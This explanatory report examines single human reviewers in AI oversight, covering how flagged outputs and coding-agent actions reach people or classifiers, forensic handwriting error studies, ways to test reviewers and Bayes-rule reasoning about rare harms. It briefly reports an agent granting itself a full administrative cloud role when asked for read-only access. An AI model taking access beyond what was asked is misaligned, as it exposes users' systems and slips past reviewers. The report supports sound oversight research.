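# Single human reviewers in AI oversight: error, fatigue, bias and when to add a second reviewer

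## How flagged AI outputs reach a human reviewer

Companies that run AI systems cannot have people read everything the systems produce, so an automated check scans conversations and actions first. The check is often another AI model trained to spot particular kinds of trouble. It marks suspicious answers and actions for a person to look at, and these are called flagged outputs. A human reviewer then decides on each one, usually by clearing it, blocking it or escalating it to someone with more time or authority. In a single review, one reviewer's decision takes effect without anyone else having to agree.

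Laws and official guidance also usually require only one person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as involving at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EU's AI Act requires two people only for remote biometric identification.

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false clear lets through something harmful, as when a shop guard waves past a customer with a stolen coat in a bag. A false block stops or penalises something harmless, as when the guard detains a customer who paid. The expected number of each kind depends partly on the base rate, the share of items in the queue that are harmful. If five of every thousand people leaving the shop have stolen something, a guard who checks everyone faces a base rate of 0.5 percent.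 A guard who checks only people who set off the gate alarm faces a higher one. Reviewers of flagged outputs are like the second guard, because a machine has already picked their cases.

### A flagged conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT. Classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists scan what users write and do, and other tools compare uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Reports from other users can also raise a flag, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). The flag often applies to a whole conversation or account, because a message that looks harmless by itself may be part of a worrying pattern.

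"Trained personnel" then read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The case can leave their hands in three ways:

- They dismiss it or mark it low priority. The user never learns of the review, so nobody appeals. If one person made this call, that person's judgement is final.
- They find a serious violation, and OpenAI disables the account and may ban the user's other accounts. This takes effect at once. The user can appeal, so the first judgement is final only for people who let it stand.
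- They escalate it. A smaller set of cases gets a deeper investigation against structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

OpenAI gives no number of reviewers for any of these steps. It is slightly more specific about Trusted Contact, a feature that alerts a friend or relative when an adult user seems at risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that "a small team of specially trained people" will review the situation before any alert is sent, with a target of under one hour. This could mean that several people judge each alert or that they share a queue and each judges alone, a difference that matters a good deal in deciding how far to trust the alert.

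The best-known false clear in this pipeline involved more than one person. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected the account of the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to a Canadian minister that the account went to human review and that OpenAI banned it, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. About a dozen employees debated the question, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, and The Decoder reported that management made the decision. Hard cases can involve many people and still be settled by a single decision from management. This case also produced two verdicts, a block on the account and a clear on the police referral. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today under its revised criteria. Some apparent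 reviewer errors may therefore come from the rule that reviewers apply.

False alarms can also do harm. OpenAI passed more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities from July to September 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no count of the conversations behind the referrals and no number of resulting charges. One referral led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer over alleged plans, discussed with ChatGPT, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his queries, without ChatGPT's replies. It is still disputed whether the referral was a false alarm or saved the boy.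 OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027 but has not said which metrics it will include.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes figures that come closer to a count of false blocks. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, and about 0.4 percent of all bans were overturned. The false-block rate probably lies between these two figures. One in ten is probably too high for bans in general, because people who appeal are likely to have better cases than people who do not, and 0.4 percent is likely too low, because it counts every ban without an appeal as correct. Anthropic does not disclose how many people decide a ban or an appeal, or how many of the bans involved a person at all. There is no matching figure for false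 clears, because a harmful user whom a reviewer has cleared has no reason to complain.

Some reports may get no decision. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's EU form. The test was small, and silence does not prove that nobody looked. But the result fits with Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, which describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who cannot keep up. When an output waits in a queue until the danger has passed, the delay has the same practical effect as a false clear.

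### A coding agent's next action

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, and its reviewer has often been the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was originally designed to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. One person's approval is enough to run the command, and if it deletes the wrong files, an appeal may come too late to recover them. The prompts covered routine commands as well as dangerous ones, and users approved 97 percent of them.

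Anthropic has since moved most of this work to a classifier. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans run in "auto mode" by default (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then tries a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

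The classifier therefore now makes the final judgement on the actions it clears, and no person sees them beforehand. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may let some risky actions through and block some benign ones. The user now mostly sees actions that the classifier has already blocked. The share of risky actions should be far higher among these than it was among all commands, so the user's job has changed even if the button looks the same. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves.

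On GitHub, the code-hosting service, the Copilot agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval before it joins the main code. If a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the change cannot supply one. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that "another reviewer must approve", so the person who wanted the change is not the only one to judge it. By default, the automated jobs that test the new code also wait until one person clicks to allow them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets.

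GitHub has loosened both arrangements during 2026. Since March, administrators have been able to remove the wait before the automated jobs (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Since September, they have also been able to let a review by Copilot count towards the required approvals, though this setting is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). When it is on, a programmer in a repository that requires one approval can meet the requirement without a second person reading the change. Anyone who audits such a repository has to check whether each approval came from a person or from Copilot, as well as how many approvals there were.

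### Judgements that become training data

People also judge AI outputs to improve later models. Human trainers review Claude's responses during training and reinforce the better and safer ones "over thousands of iterations", according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). This review doesn't block any responses, and a response doesn't have to be flagged to be included. Each judgment becomes a label used to train the model to produce more or fewer responses of that kind. One wrong label among thousands probably has little effect. A mistake that many trainers share is more serious, because training can make the model repeat it and users cannot appeal it. Anthropic does not disclose how many trainers judge each response.

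In a related OpenAI project, "Project Lily", hundreds of contractors reportedly read real ChatGPT conversations, as Constantin (2026) wrote in September in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The purpose is to evaluate models, and the chats are anonymised, though OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain visible, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). The number of contractors does not show how many people read each chat. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to report on their automated tools and human moderators. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI writes that human oversight supplements its automated systems, but does not explain how many people judge a case.

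### The mail-ballot signature as a comparison

Little has been published about the mistakes made by people who review AI outputs. Signature verification is a useful comparison because it is an older job that involves similar judgments, and researchers have measured error in it. In the 2020 US general election, about 73 million people voted by mail, and officials in 31 states and the District of Columbia compared the signature on the return envelope with one on file, according to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project's *Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (2021).

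The Los Angeles Times article *"Ripe for error"* describes how election workers in many states check signatures on ballot envelopes. A worker scans the envelope's barcode to bring up one or more signatures from the voter's file, then compares them with the one on the envelope and decides in as little as five seconds. If the signatures seem to match, the ballot goes on to be counted; otherwise, the worker sets it aside for further review. In some large counties, including Los Angeles County, a computer program checks the signatures first and people review only the possible mismatches, which is nearly how flagged AI outputs reach a human reviewer.

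In 2020, 29 states and the District of Columbia had a process for telling voters about a missing or mismatched signature so that they could fix it, typically by confirming that the ballot was theirs. Texas, Mississippi and a few others rejected the ballot without offering that chance. Voters aren't notified when a signature is accepted, so nobody hears about a forgery that passes review. The same is true when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a ChatGPT flag.

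Both jobs call for a yes-or-no verdict after a brief look, and wrongdoing seems to be rare in both. The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project found isolated cases of fraud in the history of mail voting but no evidence of widespread fraud. Some forgeries may have been missed, since one good enough to pass leaves little trace. Researchers can also collect genuine and forged signatures, show them to handwriting examiners, and count the mistakes against a known answer, which chat logs seldom provide.

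However, the two kinds of review differ in several ways, and the lack of a reference sample is probably the most important. An election worker has at least one real signature to compare with the new one. Even that is few by professional standards. Emily Will, a forensic document examiner whom the Los Angeles Times interviewed, likes to have at least 20. A reviewer reading a conversation about violence usually has no sample of how this user sounds when joking, writing fiction or planning a crime. The company also can't settle the question by writing to the user, as an election office can.

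Harm also comes in degrees, whereas a signature is either the voter's or somebody else's. Anthropic graded flagged coding sessions on a severity scale from 0, for a reversible change inside the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible damage across a company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Two reviewers who agree about what an agent did can still disagree about whether to block it, because they set different severity thresholds for blocking.

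A capable model's mistake may also look exactly like competent work. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mistake. To catch it, a human reviewer would have had to know what that role permits, and the EDPS warns that people who feel less qualified than a system tend to defer to it.

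Some of these differences make AI review easier. A reviewer at OpenAI can read the surrounding conversation, which provides far more information than a pen stroke, and a command that wipes a database is easier to recognise than a practised forgery. The signature evidence probably applies best to quick verdicts on isolated items, such as a coding agent's permission prompt or the first look at a flagged message. It applies much less well to slow, escalated cases. Even for quick verdicts, it is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes single reviewers make than to how often an AI company's reviewers make them.

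## How to measure how often one reviewer is wrong

Handwriting researchers can count an examiner's mistakes because they know who wrote each page. They give examiners pairs of pages, some by the same writer and some by different writers, and record how often the examiners judge a pair wrongly.

### The FBI and Noblis study

The largest test of this kind came from a five-year project at the FBI Laboratory and the research company Noblis. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022), 86 practising examiners each made up to 100 comparisons over about ten months. The test used ordinary handwriting and excluded signatures. Most of the questioned samples filled about half a page, which gives an examiner far more to work with than the signature on a ballot envelope.

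In each comparison, the examiner looked at scans of one questioned sample and up to five samples from a known writer. The examiner chose one of five conclusions about whether that person wrote the questioned sample: "written", "probably written", "no conclusion", "probably not written" or "not written". The known writer had written the questioned sample in 44 percent of comparisons, but nobody told the examiners this. They worked alone, although 88 percent of them need a colleague to check their work in normal casework.

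Of the 180 comparison sets, 102 had different writers, and the researchers made these difficult on purpose. Software and untrained people searched a pool of more than 4,500 writers for pairs with similar handwriting, and examiners on the research team then removed the pairs they considered easy. Ten of the remaining pairs were twins.

Leaving aside second answers to repeated sets, the examiners gave 6,576 responses:

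| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer (2,863 trials) | Different writers (3,713 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written | 1.1% | 29.6% |

The study's main error rates include only definite mistakes. Examiners declared a false match in 3.1 percent of different-writer trials (114 of 3,713) and wrongly excluded the writer in 1.1 percent of same-writer trials (32 of 2,863). In a check of ballot signatures, a false match would be a false clear and a wrong exclusion would be a false block.

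Few examiners had a false-match rate close to the average. About half made no false matches, while eight made 61 of the 114 false matches. If those eight judged a typical number of different-writer pairs, the rate for everyone else was about 1.6 percent. The examiner with the highest rate, 24 percent, rarely used the "probably" answers, and so also gave a correct definite answer in 92 percent of same-writer trials.

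The same trade-off appeared on a larger scale when Hicklin and colleagues compared examiners who had at least two years of supervised training with those who had less, had taught themselves or had testified in court before finishing their training. The less trained group gave definite answers 60 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the other group, and gave both more correct and more incorrect definite answers. A manager who counted only correct definite answers would have preferred the less trained group, even though it included all five examiners with the most frequent false matches. Years of experience had no detectable association with performance.

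The error rate also depended on which pairs the examiners compared. They declared a false match in 8.7 percent of trials with twins and 2.5 percent of trials with other pairs, and a single pair of twins accounted for 13 of the 114 false matches. With a different set of pairs, the same 86 people could have averaged well above or below 3.1 percent. Examiners had rated most of the comparisons on which they made false matches as easy or very easy, so their difficulty ratings were of little use in predicting these errors.

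The researchers also tested whether examiners agreed with themselves. They gave each person who finished the study ten sets a second time, renumbered and with a median of 70 other sets in between. Examiners repeated their own conclusion exactly in 68 percent of cases and came within one step of it in 92 percent. In 1 percent they switched from one definite answer to the opposite one. Most of the changes were therefore in how confident the examiners were. That is reassuring for a laboratory that reports degrees of confidence, but less so for a reviewer who has only two options, because a small change in confidence near the dividing line can reverse the verdict.

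Examiners often didn't repeat a definite mistake when they saw the same set again. Of the 20 false matches they made on these sets the first time, they repeated eight. Different examiners were less likely to share a mistake, making the same false match 7.9 percent of the time. But the examiner with the most false matches saw three of those sets again and repeated the mistake on all three.

### How to count "no conclusion"

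The 3.1 percent figure soon drew an objection. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that it understates how often examiners would implicate an innocent person, and recalculated it with three changes:

- The original figure includes "no conclusion" answers in the total, which in effect treats them as correct. Without them, the false-match rate is 114 out of 3,166, or 3.6 percent.
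- A wrong "probably written" can harm a defendant too, since jurors may treat it much like a definite match. With those answers counted as errors, the rate is 8.2 percent.
- Some examiners did not complete all their comparisons. Among those who did, the rate is 9.1 percent, or one wrong judgement in eleven.

In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that no single number can describe an examiner's performance and that their appendix already reported several rates, including the one that leaves out "no conclusion" answers. They also corrected Kukucka's 8.2 percent to 9.3 percent. The correction looks right, because Kukucka counted 147 wrong "probably written" answers, but 4.8 percent of 3,713 trials is about 178.

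The researchers have a good reply to the criticism about unfinished comparisons. They controlled the order of the sets, so examiners could not pick the easy ones and skip the rest, and they kept the mix representative even for someone who stopped halfway. Kukucka also cites two studies of mock jurors and lay readers to argue that jurors treat "probably" like "definitely", but the researchers say that neither study supports this claim.

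For a reviewer of flagged outputs, what happens after the verdict matters more than the argument about jurors. If the reviewer can choose only "clear" or "block", an output they consider probably harmless goes through just like one they consider certainly harmless. Kukucka's way of counting wrong answers then fits better, and it gives handwriting error rates of 9.3 percent for false matches and about 3.5 percent for wrong exclusions among the trials in which the examiner gave an answer. A forensic laboratory that reports the word "probably" and explains its limitations has more reason to count "probably" answers separately from definite ones.

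Reviewers who are unsure can often escalate a case instead of deciding it. Escalation is the closest equivalent to a "no conclusion" answer, and such answers can make a comparison of two people very misleading. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* gives an example from a test in which professional examiners and novices had to distinguish genuine from disguised handwriting. The professionals were right in 73 percent of trials, wrong in 4 percent and undecided in 23 percent. The novices were right in 80 percent, wrong in 12 percent and undecided in 8 percent. The novices were right more often across all trials, but among decided cases the professionals were right about 95 percent of the time and the novices about 87 percent.

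A reviewer who escalates every item never makes an error but is no use. A fair record of a reviewer should therefore include the share of items escalated alongside the error rates, with separate shares for harmful and harmless items. The company may want reviewers to escalate harmful items, but escalating harmless ones uses up an expert's time.

### Signatures, experts and untrained people

The errors follow a different pattern with signatures. *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (Kam, Gummadidala and colleagues, 2001) reports the first controlled comparison of examiners and laypeople on this task. Each person compared six known signatures by one writer with six unknown ones, without knowing how many of the unknown ones were genuine. Examiners accepted 0.49 percent of the forged signatures, compared with 6.47 percent for laypeople. They rejected 7.05 percent of the genuine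 signatures, compared with 26.1 percent for laypeople.

Both groups made far more false blocks than false clears, the reverse of the pattern in the FBI and Noblis study. The tasks differed in several ways, and a signature that somebody has tried to copy may prompt more suspicion than a page written naturally. The direction of error in one task is a poor guide to its direction in another, so an AI company cannot know whether its reviewers lean towards clearing or blocking until it measures their errors.

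Kam and colleagues also paid the laypeople under three incentive schemes and found no significant difference between the results. This suggests that the laypeople lacked skill more than motivation, at least in a short test they knew they were taking.

Later experiments still found that experts make fewer errors than laypeople. Crot and Marquis (2024), in *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination*, combined the published studies and found an average error rate on signatures of 2.5 percent for experts (ranging from 0 to 4.86 percent across studies) and 19.55 percent for laypeople (10.68 to 28 percent). Experts made fewer errors partly because they declined to answer more often. Across signatures and longer texts, they gave inconclusive answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for laypeople, though the expert figure varied greatly between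 studies.

Experts also seem to do better than novices only when they have enough information to judge. In *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability* (2024), 45 examiners from nine countries and 101 novices judged nine signature comparisons. The examiners did better than the novices on signatures of medium and high complexity, but not on the simplest ones. They also recognised only 11 percent of disguised signatures, which the writer had deliberately distorted. The experiment was not meant to estimate error in casework, and nine comparisons would be too few for that. But the result for simple signatures probably has a parallel in AI review, where a specialist who sees one ambiguous message without the rest of the conversation may do no better than anyone else.

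Rejection rates in real elections don't fit the lay results, even though election workers usually have less training than examiners and may spend only a few seconds on a signature. According to *Validating Vote-by-Mail Ballots* (2026), a paper in *Political Research Quarterly*, local officials reject roughly one percent of mail ballots. If workers turned away 26 percent of genuine signatures and nobody corrected them, the rejection rate would be many times higher.

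The rejection rate could be low for several reasons. Most voters sign their own ballots and may do so fairly consistently. Workers may accept anything that looks roughly right, which would reduce false blocks but increase false clears. Some signatures that the first worker doubted are also accepted after further review or after the voter confirms the ballot, so the first worker's error rate could be well above one percent. The rejection rate can't show how often the first worker is wrong, because it includes both correct and wrong rejections.

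Differences between places are also hard to interpret. Space Coast Daily's *New Research Highlights Challenges in Validating Vote-By-Mail Ballots* (2026) says the paper found that the process is highly subjective and varies widely between jurisdictions. If two counties treat similar signatures differently, at least one is wrong, but the difference does not show which. A statewide average can also hide unequal treatment of voters. For this reason, Herndon, Oskooii and Rios (2026) investigate racial gaps in signature rejections in *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter-Side Factors?*.

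### People judging AI outputs

Less than 0.01 percent of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), and no company has run or shared a test of the people who do this review. The available measurements come from volunteers and paid annotators doing related work.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a coding agent's permission prompt. In it, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw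 evidence of it and misread it.

The researchers also recorded gaze, heart activity and clicks. They argue that a person can look busy throughout and still not examine the part of the work that matters. Companies can easily record how long reviewers spend or how many pages they open, but these figures may be poor measures of accuracy.

A reviewer's confidence is also a poor substitute for measuring their errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People who checked a detailed record of the agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

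*BabelSafe* (2026), a collection of safety tests in many languages, gives a rough figure for judgements about content. Ten annotators judged whether each item broke a stated safety rule, a task similar to applying a company policy to one output. Their individual verdicts matched the collection's own label 88.1 percent of the time for simple user queries, but only 72.6 percent of the time for AI responses. However, a language model had produced the labels, and the annotators were checking them. Some of the mismatches on AI responses must be the model's mistakes, so the figures measure disagreement and are only a loose guide to human error.

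Giving a reviewer the same or nearly the same item twice tests their consistency without requiring a correct label, but the results conflict. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that in two datasets of human scores for AI-related questions, some about safety, the same annotators scored many near-identical items at least 15 points apart. The kind of question may explain the difference, because the similarity of two texts is fairly concrete, while how good or harmful something is leaves more room for a person's standard to drift.

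The similarity ratings also show why a consistent reviewer can still be wrong. Those annotators agreed closely with themselves but only weakly with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha for overall similarity was 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each annotator apparently had a stable standard that differed from the others'.

### How to test one's own reviewers

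None of these figures can replace measuring the reviewers who do the job. The usual way to measure them is to put test items with known answers into their normal queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a version for whole laboratories, in which testers plant flaws and record the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. To measure the reviewers alone, testers have to add the items after the automated check, so that every item reaches a person.

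Where possible, the right answer for a test item should come from how the item was made. For example, a tester can take a harmless series of commands and add one that sends a password to an outside address. Asking people for the right answer afterwards is less reliable, even when they ought to know it. *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)* reports that 100 people each judged ten digital signatures, some genuine and some simulated versions of their own. They correctly identified 56.2 percent of the genuine signatures and 59.3 percent of the simulated ones, which is not much better than chance.

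Conversations about violence are harder to construct because the rules leave room for argument. A company can instead use old cases that several experienced people studied at length and agreed on. The test measures how often a reviewer departs from the company's considered view. It will miss any mistake that the experienced people share, and it will probably be easier than the real queue because it leaves out cases they disagreed on. Reporting results separately for easy and difficult items helps, as the results for twins in the FBI and Noblis study showed.

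Reviewers should not be able to tell test items from real ones. *Forensic Handwriting Examination and Human Factors* (2021), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes blind cases, in which the examiner believes the work is real, from blind declared cases, in which the examiner knows that tests will appear but not which cases they are. The declared version seems fairer to staff and should work if the items look natural. In both versions, somebody has to remove the test item before it leads to a ban or a call to the police.

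The company should calculate two error rates, the share of harmful test items that the reviewer clears and the share of harmless ones that the reviewer blocks. A single accuracy figure can hide a serious weakness. If 190 of 200 test items are harmless, a reviewer who clears everything is 95 percent accurate but misses all 10 harmful items.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports how well one annotator found wrong labels in image collections used to test AI systems. The researchers added images whose correct labels they knew. The annotator never called a correct label wrong, but accepted 29 percent of the wrong labels as correct. The same annotator would have had a perfect score on a test that contained only correct labels.

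With both rates in hand, the company can also correct its count of problems in the queue. The formula in *Hard or Mislabeled?* is:

true share = (observed share − false-block rate) ÷ (1 − false-block rate − false-clear rate)

If a reviewer with the annotator's two rates marks 10 percent of a queue as harmful, the true share is 0.10 ÷ 0.71, or about 14 percent, so roughly four of every hundred items in the queue were harmful but cleared. This estimates the false clears that no user will ever appeal. Its accuracy depends on the two measured rates, which can be far off when there are few test items.

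A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that a reviewer rarely misses harmful items. If a reviewer misses harmful items at a true rate *m*, and the misses are independent, the chance of catching all *n* harmful test items is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5 percent and 60 harmful items, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, so nearly one in twenty such reviewers would catch every item. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a perfect score on 60 items therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5 percent. Dividing three by the number of harmful items gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

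| Harmful test items, none missed | Miss rate that the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

A single miss in 60 raises the limit to almost 8 percent, and three misses raise it to about 12 percent. The same calculation applies to false blocks, with harmless test items in place of harmful ones, and to the FBI and Noblis study. Examiners who completed at least half of that study's test averaged about 49 different-writer comparisons. An examiner who made no false matches in that many comparisons could still have a true false-match rate of nearly 6 percent. The study is therefore much better at identifying the worst examiners than at confirming that the best have low error rates.

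Collecting this many test results for one reviewer takes a long time. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), in which 14 people labelled social media comments, mixed in known-answer test items at a rate of 2 percent. At that rate, a reviewer has to work through 3,000 items to see 60 test items, or 6,000 to see 60 harmful ones if half of the test items are harmless. At five minutes per conversation, the first 3,000 would take more than six weeks of full-time work. Pooling results from a team is quicker but gives only the team's average. In a group like the FBI and Noblis examiners, that average would not show that eight people made more than half of the false matches.

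A **blind repeat** is an item that the same reviewer sees again without knowing it. It needs no answer key, so a company can use real cases, including ones that experts cannot agree on. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares blind repeats with checks against an expert's labels as ways to tell whether an annotator is making a proper effort. Repeats did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when opinion on the items was close to evenly divided. On such items, a careful annotator may disagree with an expert but should still mostly agree with their own earlier answers.

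Repeats also set a minimum for the error rate. If a reviewer clears an output once and blocks it the next time, and the output has one right answer, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. A reviewer who reverses 10 percent of repeated verdicts must therefore be wrong at least 5 percent of the time on those items. Repeats don't set an upper limit, because a reviewer can make the same mistake twice, as did the examiner who repeated all three false matches. Finding reviewers who are consistently wrong therefore requires test items, although repeats are an easy way to find inconsistent ones.

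Measurement should also lead to action when a reviewer scores too low. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, annotators whose agreement with the known answers fell below the required level had to stop, retrain on the kinds of case they had found ambiguous, and qualify again before continuing. The researchers also rechecked the affected batches and relabelled comments where necessary. A company that reviews AI outputs could likewise reopen the decisions a reviewer has made since last passing the test, starting with the clears, since nobody else is likely to question them.

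## What one verdict is worth when real problems are rare

A reviewer's error rates describe how often the reviewer misjudges items of a given kind, such as the share of harmful items the reviewer clears. But anyone who acts on a verdict, such as the company or the police, needs to know how likely it is that a blocked output was harmful. That probability also depends on the base rate, the share of all reviewed items that are harmful, and it can be surprisingly low when harmful items are rare.

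Suppose that 5 percent of flagged outputs are harmful, and that a reviewer misses 20 percent of the harmful ones and blocks 10 percent of the harmless ones. These figures are hypothetical, though the false-block rate lies between those of the examiners and the laypeople in the signature test by Kam and colleagues. For every 1,000 flagged outputs, the reviewer's decisions look like this:

| | Blocked | Cleared | Total |
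|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 blocks, about 30 percent, are correct. The clears are much more reliable, since only 10 of 865, about 1.2 percent, let through something harmful, but those 10 are a fifth of all the harmful outputs in the queue.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same results for any set of rates. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the share of harmful items that the reviewer misses and *f* the share of harmless items that the reviewer blocks, then:

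share of blocks that are correct = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

share of clears that are harmful = *bm* ÷ [*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

The rule is easier to use with odds. This reviewer blocks 80 percent of harmful items and 10 percent of harmless ones, so a block multiplies the odds of harm by eight. At a base rate of 5 percent, a block raises the odds from 1:19 to 8:19, so the blocked item is still probably harmless. A block is more likely right than wrong only if the base rate is above one in nine, about 11 percent.

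| Base rate | Blocks that are correct | Clears that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 88.9% | 18.2% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. At a base rate of 0.5 percent, more than 96 of every 100 items the reviewer blocks are harmless. At 50 percent, the main concern is real problems that the reviewer clears.

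Training can help, but how much depends on which error it reduces. At the 5 percent base rate, halving the miss rate raises the share of blocks that are correct only from 30 to 32 percent, while halving the false-block rate raises it to 46 percent. Halving the miss rate also halves the share of clears that are harmful, which halving the false-block rate barely changes.

### Street's analysis of ballot signatures

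Alex Street, a political scientist at Carroll College in Montana, applied Bayes' rule to mail ballots in *Errors and Calibration in Mail Ballot Signature Rejections* (2024). One prediction, based on error rates in handwriting research, is that election workers will reject more valid ballots than invalid ones. But Street draws an opposing prediction from research on election workers as problem-solvers, which suggests that they may try to keep wrongful rejections down.

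Street had worked through a version of the first argument in a 2020 expert report for voting groups that were suing Ohio, which they filed with the League of Women Voters of Ohio's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020). It needed three inputs:

- **Accuracy.** Street assumed that election workers do as well as the professional examiners in Kam and colleagues' test, with their false-block rate of about 7 percent. This was deliberately generous to the workers.
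- **Honest mistakes.** Some voters sign a relative's envelope. Street knew of no comprehensive record of this, but about 0.2 percent of mail ballots arrive with no signature at all, and Street guessed that people sign the wrong envelope roughly as often as they forget to sign.
- **Fraud.** Street used 0.025 percent, an estimate of how many people voted twice in 2012. It was the highest academic estimate of any kind of voter fraud that Street had seen.

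Together, the last two inputs give a base rate of 0.225 percent. By Bayes' rule, only 3 percent of rejections are then correct, so workers reject about 31 valid ballots for every invalid one. (The report gives 32 because it also counts the correct rejection.) Even if 1 percent of ballots had invalid signatures, which Street considered "utterly implausible", workers would still reject about seven valid ballots for every invalid one.

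The accuracy figure is the weak point because it is too high for real rejection rates, as the lay error rates were. In Ohio's 2016 general election, about 1.2 million people voted by mail and officials rejected 324 ballots for a mismatch, roughly one in 3,700, so they were clearly not behaving like the examiners in the experiment. Mark Songer, a forensic document examiner who gave evidence for Washington's Secretary of State in a later case, argued that comparing examiners with election officials is "like comparing apples to oranges", because officials only screen ballots within a larger system of checks.

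The Ohio count is a problem for supporters of signature checks too. At Street's base rate, about 2,700 of those ballots would have had invalid signatures, so the 324 rejections could have caught at most 12 percent of them. Either invalid signatures are much rarer than Street assumed, or officials accept nearly all of them.

This fits the second prediction. The 2024 paper found evidence for both predictions, including signs that election workers reject fewer signatures because they learn from past errors. The predictions are compatible because one is about how many ballots workers reject and the other is about how many of those rejections are wrong. Suppose workers reject only glaring mismatches, which make up half of the invalid signatures and 0.3 percent of the valid ones. At Street's base rate, they would reject 0.4 percent of ballots, and 73 percent of those rejections would still be mistakes.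 Herndon and colleagues cite the 2024 paper for an estimate of more than 80 percent, which is lower than the Ohio report's 97 percent but leads to the same conclusion.

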